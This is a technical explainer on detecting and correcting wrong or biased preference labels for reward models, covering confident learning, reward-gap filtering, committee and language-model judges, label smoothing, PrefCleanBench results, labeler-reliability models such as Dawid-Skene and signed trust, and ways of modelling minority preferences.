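Confident learning, the method behind the Cleanlab program, finds wrong labels in data that people have sorted into classes, such as photographs of animals. Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019), in *Confident Learning*, assembled it from earlier techniques. It has four steps:

1. Predict each label with a model that hasn't seen it. The developer splits the data into four parts, trains a model on three, predicts the labels in the fourth, and repeats until every item has a prediction. A model that had trained on a label might simply have memorized it.
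2. Set a threshold for each class. The threshold for "dog" is the average probability that the model gives to "dog" among the items labeled "dog". If the model is overconfident about dogs, the threshold is higher too.
3. Count the given labels against the likely true ones. A photograph labeled "fox" counts as a likely dog if its predicted probability of "dog" reaches the threshold for "dog". The counts form a table with a row for each given label and a column for each likely true label. The method then scales each row to match the number of labels people gave.
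4. Prune the data. The developer removes the items whose given and likely labels differ, and trains the final model on the rest, giving more weight to classes that lost a larger share of their items.

Confident learning assumes that the chance of each labeling error depends only on the true class. People may mistake leopards for jaguars more often than for bathtubs, but the chance of each mistake must be the same for every photograph of a leopard, whether blurred or clear. Northcutt and colleagues prove that the method then finds all the wrong labels and no correct ones, provided that correct labels are the most common in each class and the model's predictions are accurate enough.

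"Confident Learning: Estimating Uncertainty in Dataset Labels" tested the method on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, after changing 20% of the labels in a way that fits the method's assumption. The method flagged 86% of the wrong labels, and 67% of the labels it flagged were wrong. With 40% of the labels changed, removing the flagged items raised the final model's accuracy from 60% to 87%.

Naturally occurring errors are harder to find. When the researchers checked 500 flagged labels from ImageNet, a large photograph collection, only 58% had a real problem, including photographs that fit two classes. In Amazon reviews, the method flagged a one-star review that read "So this is what today's music has become?" as a mislabeled five-star review. The underlying model judged reviews by their words and couldn't detect sarcasm, so the method mistook the model's error for the reviewer's.

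Confident learning can also miss most of the errors. In *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026), reviewers found that 11.8% of the labels on 40,000 document images were wrong or doubtful. With its default settings, Cleanlab estimated between 2.0% and 6.0%, depending on which of 11 models supplied the predictions, and it flagged less than a quarter of the wrong labels.

### Choosing classes for preference labels

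To apply confident learning to preference labels, a developer has to choose the classes. The obvious classes are "first answer better" and "second answer better", but if the order is random, they give no information about the answers themselves. Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024) point out in *ROPO* that swapping the two answers also swaps the true class, so separate error rates for the two classes reduce to a single rate. That rate is an average, so it doesn't show a bias toward longer answers.

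Suppose a dataset contains 500 pairs in which the longer answer is better and 500 in which the shorter one is. Labelers choose wrongly in 5% of the first group and 30% of the second. If the classes are "first" and "second", each contains an equal mix of both groups, so the error rate is 17.5% in each class. That looks like random error. If the classes are "longer is better" and "shorter is better", the bias becomes visible:

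| | Longer is truly better | Shorter is truly better | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label favors the longer answer | 475 right | 150 wrong | 625 |
| Label favors the shorter answer | 25 wrong | 350 right | 375 |
| Total | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |

Of the labels that favor the longer answer, 24% are wrong, compared with 7% of those that favor the shorter one.

Confident learning can find all 175 errors if they are spread evenly within each class. An accurate model would then predict a "longer" label with probability 95% when the longer answer is better and 30% when it isn't. The threshold for each label is the average probability the model gives it across the comparisons that received it, which is 79% for "longer" and 66% for "shorter". The method flags the 150 wrong "longer" labels because the model gives "shorter" a probability of 70%, above the 66% threshold. It flags the 25 wrong "shorter" labels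 because the model gives "longer" a probability of 95%, above the 79% threshold.

A developer has to suspect length bias before choosing these classes. To look for sycophancy, the classes would have to be "agreeing answer better" and "correcting answer better". Each choice can reveal one bias and hide others, so the developer still has to decide which features to examine.

### When the model has learned the bias

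Real errors are unlikely to be spread evenly. Labelers may judge most short answers fairly but be misled when a longer one looks especially thorough. Suppose all 150 wrong "longer" labels come from 200 such pairs. Labelers are then wrong on 75% of these pairs and right on all 300 others in which the shorter answer is better, but the totals in the table stay the same.

A model that predicts labels accurately now gives "longer" a probability of 75% on those 200 pairs. The thresholds rise to 90% for "longer" and 84% for "shorter". The 200 pairs reach neither, so confident learning flags none of the 150 errors. It still flags the 25 wrong labels that favor the shorter answer, and removing them raises the share of labels favoring the longer answer from 62.5% to 64%. If the developer kept removing the labels to which the model gives the lowest probability, the next ones removed would be the 50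 labels that correctly favor the shorter answer in the misleading pairs.

Predicting each label with a model that wasn't trained on it doesn't help, because the model's training labels contain the same bias. A better model wouldn't help either, since the model in this example already predicts the labelers' choices perfectly. Confident learning flags labels that are unusual for their kind of pair, and in the misleading pairs those are the correct labels.

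### Reward gaps across training runs

A developer can use the reward gap instead of classes. This gap is the chosen answer's score minus the rejected answer's score, so a negative gap means the reward model disagrees with the label. One training run may give a negative gap by chance, so in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) trained ten reward models on Anthropic's HH data in different random orders and averaged their gaps.

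The average gap was negative for about 25% of pairs, even though the models had trained on those labels. In one such pair, a user asked how to study efficiently for a test. The labeler had preferred "That's a tough one" to a paragraph of advice, and the average gap was −5.86. In the validation set, GPT-4 agreed with 95.6% of the original labels for the 500 pairs with the highest gaps, 54.4% for pairs with gaps near zero, and 16.4% for the 500 pairs with the lowest gaps.

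The researchers also divided the training data into tenths by gap and trained a new reward model on each. The models trained on the two tenths with the lowest gaps did worse than chance on validation data, and reversing the labels in those tenths made the models much better. This is some evidence that the labels were wrong, but a minority with different tastes would produce the same result, because a reward model trained only on labels that conflict with the majority would predict the majority's choices badly.

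Ten training runs on the same labels reduce the effect of chance in training, but not of bias in the labels. The results also depended on the choice of validation labels. Models trained without correcting or softening labels did best on the original validation labels, but the corrected models did better overall when the researchers added validation labels from GPT-4. Wang and colleagues conclude that the uncorrected models had overfitted to errors. That is plausible, but it assumes GPT-4 was usually right where it disagreed with the labelers.

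### Committees and language-model judges

A developer can check suspect labels with outside models rather than models trained on those labels. In the committee approach, which Yeh and colleagues used to study the HH labels, several public reward models vote on each label, and the developer can act when all of them or a majority vote against it. Alternatively, a language model can score both answers, and the developer treats the label as wrong if the rejected answer scores higher.

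Outside models can detect a bias peculiar to one group of labelers, but they help less with biases common across preference data, because they may share them. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) found that reward models and language-model judges preferred structured answers 89.5% of the time and verbose ones 60.1%. Six models with that tendency could unanimously support a label that favors padding. They could also reject a correct label that favors a short answer, and their agreement would make the rejection look justified.

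The instructions to a judge can add their own bias. *Clean First, Align Later* (Yeh and Li, 2025) used GPT-4o to check labels by rating the answers' harmlessness, helpfulness and "level of detail". A judge that follows this instruction will tend to favor longer answers. It may overrule a labeler who found the extra detail useless, though the developer who wrote the prompt may not have meant to decide whether more detail makes an answer better.

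### Giving suspect labels less weight

Label smoothing treats every label as slightly doubtful, so the developer doesn't have to find the wrong ones. Where p is the probability that the reward model gives to the recorded choice, the loss becomes

−(1 − α) log p − α log(1 − p).

With α = 0.1, each label counts as 90% evidence for the recorded choice and 10% for the opposite. This prevents extreme scores, since even a unanimous preference gives a score gap of at most 2.2. Wang and colleagues found that label smoothing helped most with the strongest preferences, where an ordinary reward model learned superficial patterns.

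Smoothing can't correct a systematic error because it shrinks all reward gaps without changing which answer scores higher. If 60% of labels favor the longer of two equally good answers, smoothing reduces the longer answer's lead from 0.41 to 0.32. It also reduces the lead of a better answer that wins 90% of the time, from 2.20 to 1.52.

Other methods give less weight to particular labels. Many choose these labels by their training loss, assuming that wrong labels are harder to fit. Liang and colleagues show that the ordinary loss is a poor way to separate correct labels from wrong ones. Suppose people prefer the better answer 60% of the time, and 30% of the labels are then flipped at random. Only 54% of the labels now favor the better answer, so a fully trained model gives a correct label a probability of 54% and a wrong one 46%. While the model is still training, the wrong label is certain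 to have a higher loss only if the model's probabilities are within four percentage points of these values.

ROPO gives less weight to labels that contradict the model, and alternates between training the policy and discarding the labels with the highest loss. When 40% of labels were artificially flipped, the policy's win rate fell by at most 4%. But in the earlier length example, the 150 systematic errors would have a lower loss than the 50 correct labels on the same pairs, so such a filter would tend to discard the correct labels first.

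*RE-PO* (2025) estimates a confidence for each label and weights the label by it during training. In one pair, the prompt asked for only a single number from 1 to 14. The chosen answer began with the right number but continued with a long series of unrelated problems and false statements. RE-PO gave this label a confidence of 0.037, so it had little influence on training. Discounting this label is easier to defend than a judgment about how much detail a user wants, because the chosen answer violated the prompt's instructions.

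### Error rates that vary from pair to pair

Recent methods no longer assume one error rate for each class. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, estimate a separate flip probability ε for each pair. They use it in the formula Luo and colleagues used to compare treatments, with w = 1 − ε, so training reverses a label when ε is above one half. They estimate ε from the average length of the two answers, how much their lengths differ, how predictable their text is, and the policy's current scores for them.

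Xu and colleagues chose features that stay the same when the two answers switch places. The method can therefore learn that labels are less reliable when the answers differ greatly in length, but not that the labels tend to err toward the longer answer. It assigns the same ε whether a label favors the longer or the shorter answer, although in the example above 24% of labels favoring the longer answer are wrong, compared with only 7% of those favoring the shorter.

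Directional errors need two rates. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CleanRM*, use them for ratings of single answers, but the mathematics also works for the length classes. If μ is the chance of a wrong label when the longer answer is better, and ν is the chance when the shorter one is, then

share of labels favoring longer = (1 − μ − ν) × share of pairs where longer is better + ν.

With μ = 5%, ν = 30% and an even split of pairs, the right-hand side is 62.5%, which matches the 625 labels in the table. But error-free labels would also give 62.5% if the longer answer were better in 62.5% of pairs. The paper notes that such rates generally can't be identified from the noisy labels alone. It estimates them by adjusting the rates until the corrected labels resemble a small set of trusted labels on similar text.

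Once the developer knows the error rates, they can correct the loss without deciding which labels are wrong. In the example, each label favoring the shorter answer contributes 1.46 times the usual loss for that choice, minus 0.46 times the loss for the opposite choice. For labels favoring the longer answer, the factors are 1.08 and 0.08. After weighting, the labels add up to 500 for each side, as they would without errors. The correction is exact on average if the rates are right. If the developer overestimates ν, the correction overrules people who really preferred the longer answer.

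SelectiveRM, an earlier method from Pan and colleagues, needs no trusted labels. It compares each label with the model's predictions for similar text and leaves out the fraction that fits worst. When they flipped 20% of the training labels in the HelpSteer data, the method reduced the reward model's mean squared error from 0.083 to 0.063. They acknowledge that it may fail when errors follow a pattern that looks like a real preference, as length bias does. Their published tests flipped positive and negative labels at fixed rates, so they provide little evidence about that case.

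Studies in this area often test methods by flipping a fixed share of the labels. *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* (2026), for instance, compares label smoothing and other methods with 0%, 20% and 40% of labels flipped. A method can do well on these tests without being able to find errors that labelers share.

### PrefCleanBench

PrefCleanBench, the benchmark that Yeh and Li built, compares 13 cleaning methods on labels that nobody flipped on purpose. Its four datasets are HH, UltraFeedback, PKU-SafeRLHF and HelpSteer2. Eight of the methods use models to find wrong labels. They combine four ways of flagging labels with two treatments, removal and reversal:

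- GPT-4o scores the rejected answer higher.
- The pair has one of the lowest reward gaps, averaged over eight models trained on the dataset.
- All six models in a committee of public reward models reject the label.
- More than half of the committee rejects it.

The other five methods use simpler signs of quality, such as how many topics a prompt covers.

They trained Llama3-8B with DPO on each cleaned dataset and scored its answers with a reward model that wasn't on the committee, though it may share the committee's biases. The table gives the average scores, which are comparable only within a column.

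| Flagged by | Treatment | HH | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cleaning | none | 6.00 | 4.11 | 6.32 | 6.51 |
| GPT-4o | Remove | 6.11 | 4.19 | 6.93 | 5.66 |
| GPT-4o | Reverse | 5.77 | 3.99 | 5.75 | 5.30 |
| Reward gap | Remove | 6.33 | 3.89 | 6.48 | 6.53 |
| Reward gap | Reverse | 5.25 | 4.11 | 6.13 | 5.21 |
| Whole committee | Remove | 6.28 | 4.05 | 3.27 | 5.21 |
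| Whole committee | Reverse | 6.84 | 4.02 | 3.20 | 5.37 |
| Committee majority | Remove | 7.29 | 4.25 | 8.48 | 6.83 |
| Committee majority | Reverse | 7.01 | 4.03 | 3.18 | 5.46 |

Removing labels did better than reversing them in 13 of the 16 comparisons. The difference was largest on PKU-SafeRLHF, where removing the labels that a majority rejected raised the score from 6.32 to 8.48, while reversing them lowered it to 3.18. Majority removal was the only method in the table that improved the score on every dataset. It also helped in 30 of 32 combinations of dataset and training algorithm, and in 15 of 20 combinations of dataset and base model.

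Yeh and Li explain that reversing a label repairs a pair only if the labeler picked the worse of two usable answers. If both answers are harmful, the reversed label still rewards a harmful one. They read 50 HelpSteer2 pairs that the majority had flagged and 50 that it had kept. Many of the flagged prompts were poor, such as a bare greeting or a request to describe products without any product data, and the answers to them were generic or made up. Some of the flagged labels were correct, so reversing them created new errors.

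This explanation suggests that majority removal works partly by filtering out bad prompts. Two of the simpler methods support that reading. Without using the labels, they kept about 6,000 prompts chosen for complexity or variety, and they raised the score to 6.72 and 6.77 on HH and to 7.03 and 7.17 on PKU-SafeRLHF. A higher score after cleaning is therefore weak evidence that the method found labelers' errors. The researchers note that, without known correct labels, the benchmark can't measure how many errors a method finds or how many good labels it discards.

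On PKU-SafeRLHF, removing only the labels that the whole committee rejected cut the score to 3.27, although the majority rule removes all of those labels and more. The choice of scoring model doesn't explain the drop, because two other reward models ranked these policies in the same order. The earlier explanation about reversing labels doesn't apply either, because this method only removes them. Until someone explains the drop, a developer shouldn't assume that removing fewer labels is safer.

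They also suggest that a committee beats a single judge because its votes split on pairs where both answers are bad, making removal more likely. But if judges choose at random on those pairs, a committee makes removal less likely. A single judge would reject the label half the time, while at least four of six independent judges would reject it only 34% of the time. The committee's advantage probably comes from something else, such as better judgment on the remaining pairs.

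### Removing or reversing flagged labels

Whether reversing the flagged labels helps depends on how many of them are wrong. Suppose a method flags 1,000 labels and 60% of them are wrong, which is about the share of flagged ImageNet labels that had a problem.

| Treatment | Right labels left among the 1,000 | Wrong labels left among the 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Keep | 400 | 600 |
| Reverse | 600 | 400 |
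| Remove | 0 | 0 |

Reversing the labels leaves fewer errors than keeping them whenever more than half are wrong. When 60% are wrong, reversal has only a small advantage over removal. If the remaining errors were random, the 1,000 reversed labels would be about as useful as 40 reliable ones for training a reward model on close pairs. But the 400 new errors are unlikely to be random, because they occur where the labeler was right and the flagging model was wrong. Reversal therefore adds that model's biases to the data. It is easier to justify when 95% are wrong, because the reversed labels would then be worth about 810 reliable ones.

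Reversal did best on HH, where both committee rules beat no cleaning, and reversing the unanimous rejections beat removing them, 6.84 to 6.28. Wang and colleagues also had their success with reversal on HH. The dataset may suit reversal because many of its errors are simple, as Yeh and colleagues found when new labelers reviewed pairs that a committee had unanimously rejected. Reversal also beat removal on UltraFeedback with reward gaps, but its score of 4.11 only matched the score from the original data.

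Removing mislabeled pairs shrinks the dataset and may also make it unrepresentative. In the length example, a perfect method would remove all 175 errors and leave 475 labels favoring the longer answer and 350 favoring the shorter. Every remaining label is correct, but 58% of them favor the longer answer, even though the longer answer is better in only half of the original pairs. A reward model that used only length would still score the longer answer 0.31 higher, compared with 0.51 before cleaning. Reversing the 175 labels instead of removing them would restore the even split.

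The last step of confident learning corrects this skew by giving more weight to the class that lost more labels. The weights would be 1.05 for labels favoring the longer answer and 1.43 for those favoring the shorter, which brings each side's weighted total back to 500. This works only if the classes are "longer" and "shorter". If they are "first" and "second", both classes lose the same share of labels, so they get equal weights and the skew remains.

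Removing labels can also exclude a minority's views, as Yeh and Li warn, and measuring agreement among the remaining labels won't show that those views are missing.

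## Estimating how reliable each labeler is

A developer who records which labeler made each choice can compare labelers and estimate how reliable each one is, often without knowing any correct answers. A filter that checks labels one at a time doesn't use this information. Because the estimates depend on agreement between labelers, they can correct an error that one labeler makes alone, but usually not one that most labelers share.

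### Error rates without known answers

Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, studied medical records, where different observers may enter different things about a patient and nobody knows the true entry. Their method works for preference labels when several people judge each pair:

1. Guess which answer in each pair is better, for example by majority vote.
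2. Treat the guesses as correct and count how often each labeler departs from them.
3. Guess again, giving more weight to labelers with fewer errors.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until the results stop changing.

The full method uses probabilities instead of firm guesses. A labeler who is right with probability a gets a weight of ln[a / (1 − a)], which is 2.20 at 90% and 0.41 at 60%. One labeler with 90% accuracy therefore outweighs five with 60%. At 50% the weight is zero, and at 10% it is −2.20, so a choice by a labeler with 10% accuracy counts as evidence for the other answer.

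The procedure looks circular, but agreement rates carry real information about accuracy. If two labelers are right with probabilities a and b, and their errors are independent, then

(2a − 1)(2b − 1) = 2 × agreement rate − 1.

Suppose Ann and Ben agree on 74% of pairs, Ann and Cara on 58%, and Ben and Cara on 56%. These rates give three equations with three unknowns, and solving them shows that Ann is right 90% of the time, Ben 80% and Cara 60%. A simple majority vote would be right 88% of the time, slightly less often than Ann alone. The weighted vote always follows Ann, because her weight is larger than Ben's and Cara's combined.

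### Trusting, ignoring or reversing a labeler

Many preference datasets have only one label per pair, so there is no agreement to count. A reward model offers another comparison, because it scores every answer and each labeler's choices can be checked against the scores. The signed-trust model gives each labeler a number α:

P(A over B) = σ(α × (r(A) − r(B))).

Training fits the scores and the α values together. The table shows the effect of α when A's score is 1 higher than B's and the labeler picks B.

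| α | Predicted chance of picking A | Pull on the scores | Treatment of the labeler |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 0.73 toward B | Trust, as in ordinary reward modeling |
| 0.25 | 56% | 0.14 toward B | Down-weight |
| 0 | 50% | none | Ignore |
| −1 | 27% | 0.27 toward A | Reverse |

A labeler's α rises when their choices match the scores and falls when they contradict them. A negative α reverses all of that person's labels, which is a much larger step than reversing one suspect label.

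*Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues, 2026) introduces a version of this model called TriTrust and tests it on simulated robots and simulated labelers, not on language models. On three of four control tasks, four labelers each compared a separate set of behaviors. Three tended to pick the better behavior, and the fourth either tended to pick the worse one or chose at random.

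When the fourth labeler favored the worse behavior, TriTrust learned a negative α for that labeler and did much better than methods without labeler-specific trust. On Sweep-Into, a robot-arm task, its policy succeeded about 85% of the time, compared with 100% for a policy trained on the true reward. A method that weighted all labelers equally had a success rate near zero, and the best method that filtered individual labels reached about half of TriTrust's rate. On Cheetah-Run, where a simulated animal learns to run, TriTrust got a return of about 800 and the next-best method got at most 570. TriTrust also kept a high success rate on a door-opening task where equal weighting did badly. Its lead was smaller when the fourth labeler chose at random.

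The fourth task, Walker-Walk, used five labelers and varied how many were reliable. A labeler who was consistently wrong was more useful than one who guessed. With two reliable labelers, two random and one adversarial, the return after 500 comparisons was 533. Replacing the adversarial labeler with another random one lowered it to 263, though the difference had disappeared by 3,000 comparisons.

Few real labelers are probably this consistently wrong, apart from people who have misread which button means "better". In a separate simulation, where a labeler reversed the right choice only a quarter or half of the time, α settled near zero or slightly above it. For ordinary carelessness, then, the practical benefit of signed trust is that it gives the labeler's choices less weight.

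### Why the model needs a reliable majority

Flipping the sign of every score and every labeler's α leaves the predicted choices unchanged, because the two minus signs cancel. So we can't tell from the labels whether most labelers are right or most are wrong, which is a special case of Armstrong and Mindermann's result. A policy trained on the flipped scores would learn to give the worst answers.

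TriTrust resolves the ambiguity by starting with all scores at zero and all α values equal. The first updates therefore amount to ordinary reward modeling, and the majority of labelers determines their direction. The α values then diverge as labelers agree or disagree with the scores being learned.

Hosseini and colleagues tested this in simulations with ten labelers and every possible mixture of reliable, random and adversarial ones. When reliable labelers outnumbered adversarial ones, the scores had the correct orientation in about 99% of runs. With equal numbers, accuracy was close to chance, and with an adversarial majority the scores were usually reversed. With three reliable labelers and one adversarial, TriTrust oriented the scores correctly in all 200 runs, but a version that started from large random scores did so in only 36%.

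"Correct orientation" here means a correlation above 0.5 with the true reward, which still allows substantial errors. The proof that the labels determine everything except the sign also requires labelers to have judged some of the same pairs, but on the control tasks they had none in common. A few items with known answers could determine the sign without assuming that most labelers are reliable.

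### Two labelers with the same bias

Knowing the sign doesn't protect against a bias that most labelers share. Suppose Dana and Eli pick the longer answer 90% of the time, regardless of quality, while Farah picks the better answer 90% of the time. The longer answer is better in half of the pairs. Dana and Eli then agree with each other on 82% of pairs, and each agrees with Farah on 50%. With these rates, the earlier equation gives an accuracy of 90% for Dana and Eli and 50% for Farah, when in fact Dana and Eli are right 50% of the time and Farah 90%.

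Signed trust fails in the same way. The best fit scores the longer answer 2.2 higher, with full trust in Dana and Eli and an α of zero for Farah. Rewarding quality and trusting only Farah gives a worse fit, with an average loss of 0.57 per label instead of 0.45. More labels from the same three people would only add to the evidence against Farah.

The size of the mistake depends on the strength of the shared bias. In each row below, Farah is right 90% of the time.

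| Dana and Eli right when the longer answer is better | Right when the shorter answer is better | Their true accuracy | Their estimated accuracy | Farah's estimated accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 55% | 70% | 75% | 82% |
| 95% | 35% | 65% | 84% | 68% |
| 90% | 10% | 50% | 90% | 50% |

Farah still gets the most weight when the bias is mild. In the second row, all three labelers are right more than half the time, so the assumption of a reliable majority holds, but the estimates rank them in the wrong order.

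A developer might try to solve this by giving each labeler a separate length bias b:

P(A over B) = σ(α × (r(A) − r(B)) + b × extra length of A).

Suppose that, with every α at 1, extra length shifts Dana's and Eli's choices by 0.8 and doesn't affect Farah's. Either length has no value and Dana and Eli each have a bias of 0.8, or length has a value of 0.8 and Farah has a bias of −0.8. This is the same ambiguity between value and bias described earlier. The developer has to decide what counts as zero bias, because the labels only show how the labelers differ from each other.

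Dawid and Skene's method can sometimes do better if the classes are "longer is better" and "shorter is better", with a separate error rate for each labeler in each class. Given enough labels, it would recover the true accuracies in the first two rows, but only if Dana's and Eli's errors are independent within each class. If the same thorough-looking answers mislead both of them, their extra agreement again inflates their estimated accuracy. In the last row, Dana's and Eli's choices carry no information about quality, so the labels provide no evidence that Farah is accurate.

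### Differences in scale and knowledge

Some differences between labelers have little to do with accuracy. When people rate answers from 0 to 100, some use the whole scale and others stay between 50 and 80. Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, corrects for this by fitting a line for each labeler:

rating = slope × r(answer) + offset.

A line fitted to a few ratings is unreliable, so Raj moves each labeler's slope and offset toward the average. The labeler's own estimate gets a weight of

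variance between labelers / (variance between labelers + error variance of the estimate).

If the two variances are equal, the result lies halfway between the labeler's own line and the average. The more ratings a labeler has given, the closer the result is to their own line.

Raj tested the method on 1,394 people from the PRISM dataset. The typical error in predicting new ratings was 25.5 points with a single line for everyone, 23.7 with a separate line for each person, and 23.3 with the adjusted lines, 8.6% lower than with the single line. On PluriHarms, a dataset of harmfulness ratings, the improvement was 9.7%. The method needed about five ratings per person to beat the single line, and did worse than it with around three. It also failed with some other reward models. With two that had been trained to score coherence, the adjustment more than doubled the prediction error.

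The adjustment helps less with preference labels, because it doesn't change which answer a labeler's line ranks first as long as the slope is positive. Accuracy on pairs was 68.3% with and without it. Most of the improvement on PRISM came from the offset, which cancels when one person compares two answers. The adjustment also made predictions worse for 28% of people. It moves people with few ratings furthest toward the average, so someone with unusual views and few ratings may lose most of what made their ratings distinctive.

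Labelers also know more about some questions than others. Liu and colleagues point out that a single reliability number can't capture this, and they describe models in which reliability varies with the type of prompt or the labeler's background. *Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback* similarly adjusts the Bradley–Terry model for how well a labeler's feedback is likely to match their real preferences, given what they know. In a test where labelers were likely to be unreliable, the resulting reward models gave more weight to qualities such as factual accuracy than reward models trained with existing methods did.

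For example, suppose labelers pick the true answer 80% of the time on subjects they know and 55% on subjects they don't, with half the comparisons on each. Overall, they pick it 67.5% of the time, so an ordinary reward model scores the true answer 0.73 higher than the false one. If α is 1 for familiar subjects and 0.14 for unfamiliar ones, the same choices imply a gap of 1.39, which is closer to what labelers want when they can tell which answer is true.

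The developer needs evidence of labelers' knowledge from outside the reward model, such as their accuracy in each subject on items with known answers. If α depends only on agreement with the reward model's scores, labelers who share a misconception will look well informed.

### When disagreement reflects values

The models above assume that each answer has one correct score, so any labeler who gives a different score must be mistaken. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) drops this assumption for classification tasks. Its system predicts how each labeler in the dataset would judge a new item. The developer decides how many seats on a jury go to labelers with particular characteristics. The system then draws many such juries, averages the predicted judgments within each, and reports the median of the averages.

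The allocation of seats between groups can change the verdict. Suppose 90% of labelers belong to a group in which 40% would call a certain comment harmful, and the other 10% belong to the group the comment targets, in which 90% would. Overall, 45% of labelers would call the comment harmful, so a majority vote would accept it. If each group gets half the seats, the figure rises to 65% and the vote would reject it. The system can't determine which allocation is right, but it requires the developer to state whose judgment counts, so others can object.

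Seats based on demographic groups may miss many differences between individuals. Raj checked whether six characteristics, including age, education and political orientation, were related to how PRISM participants used the rating scale. Only gender had a statistically reliable link with their offsets, and it explained less than 2% of the variation. This result is about rating habits, so demographic groups could matter more for a question like the one about the harmful comment.

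Another approach is to infer groups of labelers from their choices. *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2025) uses the same kind of alternating procedure as Dawid and Skene. It estimates how likely each labeler is to belong to each group, trains a policy for each group on labels weighted by those probabilities, and repeats. A final step combines the policies into one that limits the largest loss for any group. In a test with simulated labelers from Britain, Indonesia, Mexico and Pakistan, the largest loss was 1.73 units of reward, compared with 3.18 for a single DPO policy. The separate policies predicted the groups' choices about as accurately as ordinary DPO did.

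Finding groups this way requires more information about each labeler than one choice between two answers provides. Chidambaram and colleagues prove this with a population in which half the people like a feature and the other half dislike it equally strongly. Every pair then splits 50–50, as it would if nobody cared about the feature. *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences* (2023) illustrates the problem with two people with strong, opposite tastes who compare coffee temperatures. When the dataset doesn't record who made each choice, a reward model designed for one person can't represent either taste.

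Asking labelers to choose among three answers can reveal the split. Suppose half of labelers want detail and half want brevity, and each step from brief to medium to detailed raises an answer's score by 2 for the first group and lowers it by 2 for the second. In any pair, each answer still gets half the choices. But when labelers choose among all three, the brief and detailed answers each get 44% of the choices and the medium one gets only 12%. If nobody cared about length, each would get a third. The even results in pairs rule out the possibility that everyone dislikes the medium answer, because it would then lose in pairs too.

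The proof for three-way choices assumes that each labeler's score is a weighted sum of known features, and that the answers vary enough in those features. The researchers tested the idea on simulated people who each had one of three personalities and made one choice. Two of the personalities were exact opposites. For those two, the policies trained on three-way choices were 58% accurate, compared with 52% and 55% for those trained on pairs. Many varied pairs from each labeler would also work, but the number needed grows with the number of features that affect the score.

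Even a developer who wants one policy for everyone needs to know something about who gave which label. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) argues that the best single policy follows the average reward across types of user, which differs from what a reward model learns from pooled labels. Suppose 70% of labelers favor answer A by 1 unit of reward and 30% favor answer B by 3. On average B is better by 0.2, yet A wins 53% of the comparisons, so the reward model scores A higher. The paper proves that standard estimation methods can't recover the variation in preferences from anonymous labels. Linking two labels from the same person is enough to overcome this limitation.

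### Telling a minority view from unreliability

A reliability model can reverse a minority's votes as well as ignore them. Suppose eight of ten labelers choose detailed answers over brief ones 90% of the time, and the other two choose brief ones 90% of the time. Overall, 74% of choices favor detail, so ordinary reward modeling scores it 1.05 higher. Signed trust gives the two dissenters an α of −1 and counts their votes for brevity as votes for detail, which raises the difference to 2.2. If half of the reference model's answers are detailed and the KL penalty has a strength of 1, the trained policy gives detailed answers 90% of the time instead of 74%. Hosseini and colleagues warn about this and say that reversal is appropriate only when labelers share an underlying objective.

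In real data, the two dissenters would probably agree with the others about facts. Their α would then be low but positive, and the reward model would learn less from their factual judgments because of their preferences about length.

Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, give an exact form to the earlier test that compares labelers with each other and with their own past choices. They prove that, for any pair of answers,

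lasting disagreement = 2 × (how often different labelers disagree − how often a labeler contradicts their own earlier choice).

The result ranges from 0, when all labelers have the same tendencies, to 1, when half the labelers always choose one answer and half always choose the other. On an evenly split pair, different labelers disagree half the time, so if labelers contradict themselves 20% of the time, the result is 0.6.

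An even split can also hide ties, because labelers who see no difference still have to choose. Letting them decline shows how common ties are. Saravanan and colleagues suggest seeking more information when many people decline, modeling people separately when lasting disagreement is high, and averaging the labels otherwise. Their simulations used 512 ordinary labels for each pair, but real datasets often have one to five. A developer would therefore have to combine results across similar pairs.

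Lasting disagreement isn't necessarily a difference in values, since a bias can be just as stable. Combining several tests narrows the possibilities:

| Labeler | Repeats own choices | Accuracy on items with known answers | Where they differ from others | Reasonable treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careless | Less often than others | Low, near chance at worst | On all kinds of pairs | Lower their α |
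| Misread the buttons | Usually | Far below chance | On all kinds of pairs | Reverse their labels |
| Biased toward length | Usually | Lower when the right answer is shorter | On pairs that differ in length | Correct for length |
| Holds a minority view | Usually | As high as others' | On questions of taste or value | Keep their labels and model the view separately |

The tests work best for labelers who fit one row. A labeler may choose correctly whenever one answer is more accurate, but still consistently pick the longer of two equally accurate answers. Assigning that labeler a low α would treat the preference for length as an error before anyone had asked them about it.

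## Adjudicating disputed labels and using a small trusted set

When the labels alone can't show whether a choice was a mistake, a developer can ask someone better informed to decide. This is called adjudication. It costs too much to use on a whole dataset, but a few hundred rulings can correct the labels they cover or serve as a trusted set for correcting the rest.

### Which labels to review

*Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026) points out that a team first has to decide whether to keep all the labels for an item or reduce them to one. If half of the labelers want a brief answer and half want a detailed one, an expert's ruling would replace a real disagreement with one person's taste. Adjudication makes sense when the developer expects that better information would settle the question.

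Teams usually send adjudicators the items on which labelers disagree, but this misses the errors that labelers share. *Beyond Majority Vote* (Cecil and Freedman, 2026) studied chatbot answers to medical questions, divided into short sections. The first labelers were medical professionals, students and AI researchers. They disagreed about 402 sections and unanimously found an error in only six. When asked to look for factual errors, GPT-5 flagged another 389 sections that the labelers had passed. Adjudicators confirmed about 90% of all the errors GPT-5 flagged, so sending them only the disputed sections would have missed many real errors.

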